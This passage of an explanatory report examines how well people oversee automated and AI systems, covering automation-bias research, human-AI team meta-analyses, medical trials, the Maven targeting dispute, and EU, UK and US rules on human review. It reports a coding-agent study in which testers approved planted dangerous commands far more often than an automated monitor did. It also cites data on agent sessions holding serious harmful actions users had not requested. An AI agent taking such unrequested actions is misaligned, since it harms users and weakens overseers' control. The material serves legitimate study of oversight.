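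Vigilance experiments found that even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Plants often made operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over from the machine is also hard, partly because skills fade without practice. A person who runs a plant by hand also knows its current state, and some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it. Someone who answers an alarm in an automated plant has to act without that knowledge when something unusual has gone wrong.

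Bainbridge also asked how the operator could know that the computer was wrong. A company installs the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster. The operator can't follow its calculations as they happen, and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". It is more feasible when checking a decision is easier than making it. A clerk can't match 3,000 invoices to purchase orders in a minute, but can see that one of them charges for chairs that never arrived.

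A person checking a machine may become complacent, monitoring it too little because it usually works. They may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it, which includes missing problems the machine did not flag. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks that compete for attention, so a clerk who also answers the phone will watch the payment system less closely than one who only watches the system. Both faults appeared in experts and beginners alike. Practice did not cure complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

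People can make worse judgments when the AI they work with is better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters who worked with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully, and assessed them less well, than recruiters who worked with a deliberately imperfect one. Some loss of attention is reasonable, because nobody can check everything and the least reliable source needs the most checking. But a person who has stopped checking can't notice when the machine's reliability changes.

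### Distrust after a visible mistake

People also reject good advice from machines. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people choose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm at work were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. When both made the same mistake, people lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the person.

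*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that this work concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err, although other researchers often cite it as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. In the paper's experiments, people usually gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

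The two results are compatible. A clerk may trust new software too much for a month, then see it pay one obviously wrong invoice and trust it too little from then on. In both periods, the clerk's trust doesn't depend much on how often the software is right.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by Dietvorst and his co-authors, found that participants were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm's forecasts if they could adjust them, and that allowing a very small adjustment worked nearly as well as allowing a large one. People seem to care more about having some say in the result than about having a lot of control. A company could exploit this by adding an "edit" button that makes its staff more comfortable with the software but leaves the decisions almost unchanged.

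### Experiments on people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The paper converted the results to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means that the average team did better than about 74% of people working alone.

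In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their review, this time covering only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The update included 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the first review.

| | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Team compared with person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), from 1,955 effects |
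| Team compared with the better of person and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), from 370 effects | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 effects |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. AI helped people, but on average the team did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

The average combines opposite results. In the 2024 review, teams beat both partners by 0.46 where the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. One group of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People sorting photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting its every answer. Vaccaro's team suspects that people who are good at a task are also better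 at judging when to overrule the machine.

A little arithmetic shows why this becomes harder as AI improves. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The team is right in

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

of all cases, which is better than the AI alone only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*. This is the earlier review-cost formula without the money. With the birds, the person had to correct at least 17 of every 27 mistakes to reach 90%. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a person who corrects half its mistakes makes the result worse by spoiling more than about one right answer in 200.

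These averages have several weaknesses. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output, so the review shows little about other arrangements. Results also varied enormously between experiments. In the update, fewer than a tenth of the effects included a measurement of the AI alone, and leaving out the most unusual of those experiments reduced the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. Small experiments reported larger benefits to people than big ones did, which may mean that researchers were more likely to publish favorable results. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, though a second AI from a different developer found no wrong numbers in another 30.

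Researchers also find out only after the experiment which of the two is better. A hospital often doesn't know whether its doctors or its software will be more accurate on next month's patients. If the law forbids the software to act alone, the hospital's choice is between a doctor with AI and a doctor without it, and in that comparison both reviews favour the combination of person and AI.

### How people stopped helping at chess

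A person's contribution can also disappear over time. Chess provides the most thorough test of this, because games have clear results and people have played with computer help since 1998. In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and programs. They used three ordinary computers and beat teams that included grandmasters. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that a good method of working with the machine could let a weak player beat a strong player whose method was poor.

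Chess programs once calculated brilliantly but misjudged long-term plans, so a person who knew their weaknesses could help. For some years this was a favourite argument for keeping people involved. The programs then lost those weaknesses, and the person became the source of the mistakes that Gwern describes. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days over one move, nearly all games at the top level now end in draws.

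Chess is an extreme case because the program has all the information that matters, which is on the board. But a clerk may have heard that a supplier is about to go bankrupt when the payment software has no record of it. However well the software reasons, the clerk's knowledge stays useful until somebody connects the software to the same source.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine has the best trials of people working with modern language models. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors scored 76% on difficult diagnoses with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors made little use of the advice available to them. In later trials, doctors benefited more from AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but neither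 arrangement clearly beat the AI alone.

Those trials used whatever advice the AI gave. To test automation bias, researchers in Pakistan added deliberate errors to the advice. They gave six written cases to 44 doctors to diagnose, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half of the doctors could consult ChatGPT's normal recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the second group scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

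The trial shows that training did not make these doctors immune to bad advice from the software. It can't show how much training helped, because every participant had taken the course. The trial's error rate is also artificial. A doctor who gets bad advice in half of all cases has far more chances to become suspicious than one whose software errs once a month. On the other hand, the doctors in the trial had no patient in front of them to contradict the computer.

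Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied mistakes that an AI made by itself. They had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering, the doctors saw the AI's answer and its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

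By the study's counts, the AI alone was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions and right in 87.5%. The doctors improved a lot with its help but would have improved more by copying its answers, which fits the pattern in the two large reviews.

The AI's citations changed the doctors' minds. When a doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and some doctors may have judged a source supportive because the AI had already persuaded them. But doctors were usually right to be swayed by a supporting source, since the AI was correct 93% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question thought a source supported its answer. It is difficult to train people out of relying on such sources because doing so works so often.

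### One dangerous command among many

The largest test of step-by-step approval comes from programming. Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

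The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well throughout.

The automated check caught most of what the testers caught. In 800 cases the check blocked a command that the tester approved, and in only 6 cases the tester refused one that the check allowed. If the testers had reviewed everything after the check and behaved as before, the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89% for the check alone.

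There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to everyday work. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A programmer connected to a company's live customer database would probably read requests more carefully. The testers may also have assumed that a test environment was harmless, in which case approving the command was not a mistake. The fall from 17% to 5% could partly reflect which testers reached 50 requests, since those who clicked through fastest would have got there soonest.

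Anthropic was also testing its own product when it wanted customers to let its agents work for longer. It chose the commands for the test, and its announcement does not include how many harmless commands the automated check would have blocked in the same sessions. That number matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, the check blocks something in about 10% of sessions, which suggests that it does not block everything.

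Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The evidence is weaker because users chose their own settings, and those doing risky work may have preferred to approve each step, and because an AI graded the sessions.

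These objections may explain much of the gap between the testers and the program, and people may well do better in ordinary work. But dangerous commands are probably rarer there, and Bainbridge would have expected people's attention to fade. Users do push back on larger questions. They rejected 39% of Claude's plans, though they may have rejected some simply because they preferred another approach. Anthropic would have to repeat the experiment with faulty plans to learn whether people are better at catching dangerous plans than dangerous commands.

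### Maven and the school in Minab

The most serious dispute about human checking in 2026 concerns the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February. American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps officers select targets. *Newsweek* reported that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours ("How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI", November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran.

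Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outlook India*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (*The Next Web*, June).

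These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A person can make the final decision and still rely too heavily on what the software shows, as the doctors in the trials did. Software can also work as its maker intended and still pass on a record years out of date. If the record said the building was a military site, a reviewer who checked the target against it would have found a match. Only someone who looked at recent pictures or listened to the warnings could have caught the mistake.

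The speed of the campaign doesn't show how carefully people checked the targets, although many commentators treat it as proof that nobody really did. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but fifty teams working side by side would have had 72 minutes for each. Planners may have examined some targets months before the war and approved others in seconds. The military's records could show when a reviewer opened each file, which images they saw, how old those images were and how many proposed targets they rejected. Without those records, neither the pace nor a human signature is enough to tell whether the review was worth anything.

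### Whether people lose the skill to check

Bainbridge worried that automation would erode the knowledge that supervisors need. She noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand, but their successors would never have done so. Today's senior programmers learned to spot bad code by writing code, and it is unclear whether the people who replace them will learn that skill if AI writes the code.

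The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Many clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced such a system. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards.

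Other doctors quickly disputed that this showed a loss of skill. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Margondai and colleagues add that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. Both should have fallen if the doctors had become worse at looking.

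*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a more careful test. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

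| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after they stopped using the AI. The inexperienced doctors did better while using it, but the researchers found no lasting improvement after adjusting for differences between patients. The trial was small, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, which is not much smaller than the fall in Poland. Each doctor had used the AI for at most a few hundred examinations, which may be too few for skills to fade.

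Pilots have lived with automation for longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that they had kept most of their manual flying skill. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, working out which instrument had failed and deciding what to do next. These mental skills are closer to what a clerk or doctor needs to supervise software. However, pupils who used calculators in school generally did as well at arithmetic as those who didn't, or better. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes the evidence that doctors lose skills as a signal from one study, not an established effect. That seems right for now, but a loss that takes ten years to develop would not yet have shown up in any trial of modern AI.

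### Giving the person a better job

The results are poor mainly when the machine proposes an answer and a person approves it. Other ways of combining person and machine look better.

Breast cancer screening in Sweden shows how to divide the work between radiologists and AI. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial of almost 106,000 women, an AI first rated each image for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. Sánchez reports that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the normal method, and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common than under the normal method, so the time saved did not come from missing more tumours. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

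A radiologist still looked at every image in MASAI. The AI decided only how much attention each image received, so that radiologists could focus on those where it was likely to matter. Vaccaro and colleagues also found, in the 2026 update, that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, so the finding is a reason to run trials but doesn't prove that dividing the work improves results.

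Another approach is to have the person answer before seeing the machine's answer, and then combine the two. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which researchers combined more than 40,000 diagnoses by doctors and five AI models in different mixtures. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI models. When the AI models failed, a doctor often knew the answer, and the AI's mistake could not influence the doctors because they had not seen it. However, the doctor still has to do the whole diagnosis, so the hospital saves no time. Another limitation is that the researchers simulated the groups from answers to written cases.

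A second machine can sometimes help the person decide what to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received ChatGPT advice, and researchers had inserted errors in half the cases. Some of the doctors also saw a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating that showed how accurate three other AI models judged the advice to be. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. However, other models will notice an inserted error more easily than one they would all have made.

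Simply asking people to look harder is less promising. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told volunteers that an AI was usually but not always right, and had them judge its answers to hard questions. After doing their own research online, the volunteers became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. In another experiment, the researchers first showed some people the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This helped when the AI was wrong but did not improve accuracy overall.

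Companies can also test their reviewers by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Margondai and colleagues suggest. Bainbridge warned in 1983 against making a system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Airports avoid this problem by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and telling the screener afterwards that the picture was a test. The screener stays alert and has no reason to think the machine is broken. Bainbridge's remedy for fading skills was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators would get the least practice.

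An accounts office could find out which of these arrangements works by assigning its invoices at random. Some would go to a clerk alone, some to the software alone, some to the software with a clerk's approval, and the rest to software that pays ordinary invoices and sends unusual ones to a clerk. An auditor would plant forged invoices in all four groups and count how many forgeries each group let through and how many genuine invoices it delayed. Planting forgeries saves time, because if the software errs on one invoice in 200, the office would have to process 20,000 invoices to see 100 errors.

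The forgeries would have to be rare, because frequent ones would make the clerks more alert than they are in normal work. The trial would therefore need many clerks and several months. Afterwards, the clerks should process a day's invoices without the software to show whether they still can. If the clerks who approve every payment let through as many forgeries as the software does alone, the company could move those clerks to the unusual invoices without making its payments less safe.

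## Whether law and liability can keep a person in charge

If a clerk misses as many forged invoices as the software does, the clerk's review does not make payments safer, and a law requiring the clerk's signature would not change that. Lawmakers have still responded to automated decisions mostly by requiring a person somewhere in the process. Their rules differ in when that person steps in. A bank may have to have an employee decide on a loan, give applicants an employee to complain to after software decides, or only keep someone who can switch the software off.

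### Article 22, phrase by phrase

France restricted automated decisions about people as early as 1978. The best-known rule of this kind today is Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Nearly every phrase in the article's opening sentence affects whom the rule protects.

| Words | What they mean | A loan application |
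|---|---|---|
| "The data subject" | A living person whose data somebody processes | The applicant, but not a company that applies |
| "shall have the right not to be subject to" | The EU's highest court reads this as a ban | The bank can break the rule even if the applicant never objects |
| "a decision" | A broad term that the regulation does not define | Refusing the loan |
| "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" | No person has a real influence on the result; profiling means using data to assess someone's health, reliability and so on | A program refuses, or an employee signs whatever it produces |
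| "which produces legal effects" | The decision changes the person's legal rights or duties | The bank cancels an existing loan agreement |
| "or similarly significantly affects him or her" | The effect is about as serious, even if legal rights stay the same | The bank's website turns down a new applicant |

Article 22 still lets software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Germany's automated tax assessments, for example, rest on a national law. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

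In practice, these exceptions often mean that a person reviews the decision after it is made instead of before. That review helps fewer people, because they have to notice a mistake and complain. If software wrongly refuses 1,000 loans, 5% of those applicants appeal and an employee corrects half of the appealed cases, then only 25 of the 1,000 get their loans.

The word "solely" leaves another gap. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that people lose the protection when a human takes part in the decision, which is probably the case for the vast majority of AI systems. EU data protection regulators tried to narrow the gap in 2018 with guidance that a token check does not count and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But an applicant who gets a refusal letter can't tell whether the employee who signed it considered the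 case or just approved the system's output.

### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) gives her score as 85.96%. SCHUFA outlined its method but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

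This left her without an explanation from anyone. The lender had made the decision but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA knew but said it had not made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. A German court had already found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

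The judgment changes where the law separates advice from decision. Although SCHUFA did not recommend a refusal, just as Durham's risk tool did not recommend custody, the court based its ruling on how far the outcome depended on the score. A bank employee's signature on the refusal would not necessarily have changed that ruling. The EDPS later proposed much the same test for supervising such systems.

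Verfassungsblog points out that the same credit score may now count as an automated decision at one bank but only as information at another. A credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point it may not know how a bank, landlord or employer will use the score. The court also set no threshold for when a bank draws "strongly" on a score. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 people with low scores probably does, but it is unclear whether one that refuses 70 does.

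The judgment still allows credit scores where an exception applies, and it left the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. In a 2025 case, brought after a phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract of about €10 a month, the CJEU added that people are entitled to an understandable account of how their data led to the result. A company can't meet this requirement by handing over a complicated formula. If it invokes trade secrets, a court or regulator has to weigh them against the person's rights.

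In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that automation could become lawful simply because a business model depends on it. She works for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), whose *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise among member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) notes that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own. Until the two agree on a final text, the 2016 wording stays in force.

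### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies whether or not a person makes the final decision. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications. Software that pays a company's suppliers is not classed as high-risk, so the accounts office could let it make every payment without breaching Article 14.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for faults, interpret, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The oversight required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a system at level 7 could comply with a human on the loop.

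The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each catches half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch three-quarters, but they catch only half if the same resemblances fool both. EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border authorities, which are likely to be among the main users.

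Article 14 also mentions automation bias, which is unusual in a law. Developers must enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the output. Awareness is a weak remedy, because training has not prevented automation bias in experiments, and it is hard to see how an inspector would check whether overseers are aware. A developer might comply by printing a warning in the manual. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on developers neglects two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the context in which people use it. An employer can make any warning useless by giving one person 3,000 cases an hour. Another article in the Act comes closer to addressing this problem by requiring employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

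None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisors. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), members approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

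A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore install loan software in November 2027 and use the same design for years without following Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The GDPR still applies to all these systems, so the bank must still follow Article 22.

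### Looser rules in Britain and partial ones in the US

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU. It has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*. The new articles come from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and took effect in February 2026. The table compares them with the other rules.

| Rule | When it applies | What the person does | Start |
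|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Software alone makes a significant decision | Decides, unless an exception applies | 2018 |
| EU, AI Act Article 14 | The system is on the high-risk list | Watches and can override or stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision lacks "meaningful human involvement" | Reviews the decision if asked | February 2026 |
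| California, privacy regulations | Software replaces people in decisions on loans, housing, education, jobs or health care | Usually decides if the consumer opts out, or hears appeals | January 2027 for existing systems |
| US federal agencies, White House memo | An AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Oversees the system and can intervene | April 2026 |

A British bank no longer needs one of the three exceptions before it lets software refuse a loan. It has to tell the applicant, listen to objections and provide a human review on request. The old restrictions remain for sensitive data. The new British wording is tougher in one respect, because a person's involvement counts only if it is meaningful, which would exclude an employee who approves every refusal without reading it.

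California's more detailed definition requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules on automated decisions do not apply to a business with such a reviewer, which gives it a reason to keep one or to claim that it has one. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024, but postponed it before it took effect.

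No federal law gives Americans a general right to have a human decide. Lenders may let a model decide whether to grant credit, but they must give specific reasons for a refusal, even if the model is complicated. The White House memo binds only government agencies. Its safeguards can apply when an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision, even if an official signs it, which resembles the test in the SCHUFA judgment.

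### Weapons and nuclear command

US military policy also requires human judgment without always requiring human approval. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government said that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and that judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander might exercise it by choosing the area, the type of target and the hours of operation, then let the weapon select individual targets. The directive requires senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some defensive systems that people supervise, such as guns that shoot down incoming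 missiles, from these reviews.

The directive therefore allows a human on the loop, and in some cases out of it. It also can't guarantee careful judgment when a person approves each strike, as the dispute over Maven shows. It mainly makes somebody senior take responsibility for a new weapon before soldiers use it.

Countries have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The main talks take place under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and proceed by consensus, so one government can block the result. The negotiators' draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is vague enough for governments with very different weapons to accept. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by 2026, and the negotiators' mandate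 ran until the convention's review conference that November. In late 2026 no treaty devoted to these weapons was in force.

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed with little difficulty on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not binding, includes no inspections, and covers only the decision itself. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI's report of incoming missiles would still make the decision, but the AI would have done most of the analysis. In a 2022 policy review, the US had already gone further by promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

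### Who pays for a chatbot's promise

Unlike these rules, liability lets a company automate what it likes but makes it pay for some of the results. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly answered that passengers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. A page it linked to gave the correct rule.

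Air Canada refused Moffatt's claim for the money and argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal said this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

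Decisions of this tribunal do not bind other courts, and the case concerned wrong information, not a deal the software had made. Most US states have adopted a 1999 model law on such deals, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led a customer's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that the exchange had broken its contract by doing so.

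The court had to decide whether the seller had known that the buyers were making a mistake. Since a program doesn't know anything in the legal sense, the judges asked what its programmer had known when he wrote it. That approach works for a program with fixed rules, but less well for an AI agent that negotiates with a supplier in its own words, because nobody has chosen its prices in advance. The company that uses the agent will probably still be responsible for the deal, much as it would be for an employee's, and may then try to recover any losses from whoever sold it the agent.

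Liability does not necessarily make a company put a person back in charge. Suppose a wrong answer from a chatbot costs an airline $800 in damages, and an employee who checks answers costs $5 per answer and catches half the errors without blocking any good answers. Checking saves money only if more than one answer in 80 is wrong. If only one misled passenger in ten makes a claim, the threshold rises to one in eight. Below that rate, the airline would do better to improve the chatbot or pay the occasional claim.

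A new EU product liability law, which applies from 9 December 2026, makes some claims easier. It counts software as a product and lets people claim for injury or damaged property without proving that the maker was careless. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a refused loan. A proposed directive on AI liability would have helped some other claimants, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Wilson and colleagues note that the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a part, which would have given companies another reason to put a human in the loop, at least on paper.

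### Who takes the blame

Ben Green's "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, as the policies expect them to. It also argues that the policies do harm, because promising human oversight lets a government buy software it could not otherwise defend. When the software fails, the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to check it. In a passage quoted by Wilson and colleagues, Green writes that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

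Rather than simply remove the employee, Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and put both to public review before using the algorithm. Some systems would fail, and the agency could not use them.

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the operator of an automated system often absorbs the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to confused pilots. Public discussion focused much more on the pilots' errors than on a cockpit that had given them little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

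The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018, partly fits this account. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crossings, and it had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. US investigators blamed her inattention, but also Uber's failure to guard against the complacency such work produces. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber still faced some consequences, as it settled with Herzberg's family and later gave up its self-driving business.

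People who defend naming a responsible person can accept both critiques and still argue that someone who may lose money or a career over a decision has a reason to ask questions before the system goes live. Liability works best if that person controls the budget and the workload. A clerk who becomes liable for every forged invoice can't hire a second clerk, and may start blocking more genuine invoices. A finance director who is liable can reduce the number of invoices per clerk, test the software or refuse to buy it.

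British banking has used this approach since 2016. Each important function at a bank has a named senior manager whom regulators can punish personally. After a botched computer migration at TSB in 2018 locked customers out of their accounts, the regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to supervise a supplier properly. In a 2020 review, about 95% of the firms surveyed told the regulator that the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But firms have a reason to praise the regime to their regulator, and fines like the one at TSB are rare, so the evidence that it changes behaviour is weak. The regime does at least avoid Elish's problem, since the regulator fined an executive rather than a technician.

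### What large companies disclose

If boards took responsibility for decisions delegated to AI, some would presumably mention the risk to investors. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. One of these, "loss of human agency", includes handing key decisions to AI systems.

| | Largest 100 companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
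|---|---|---|
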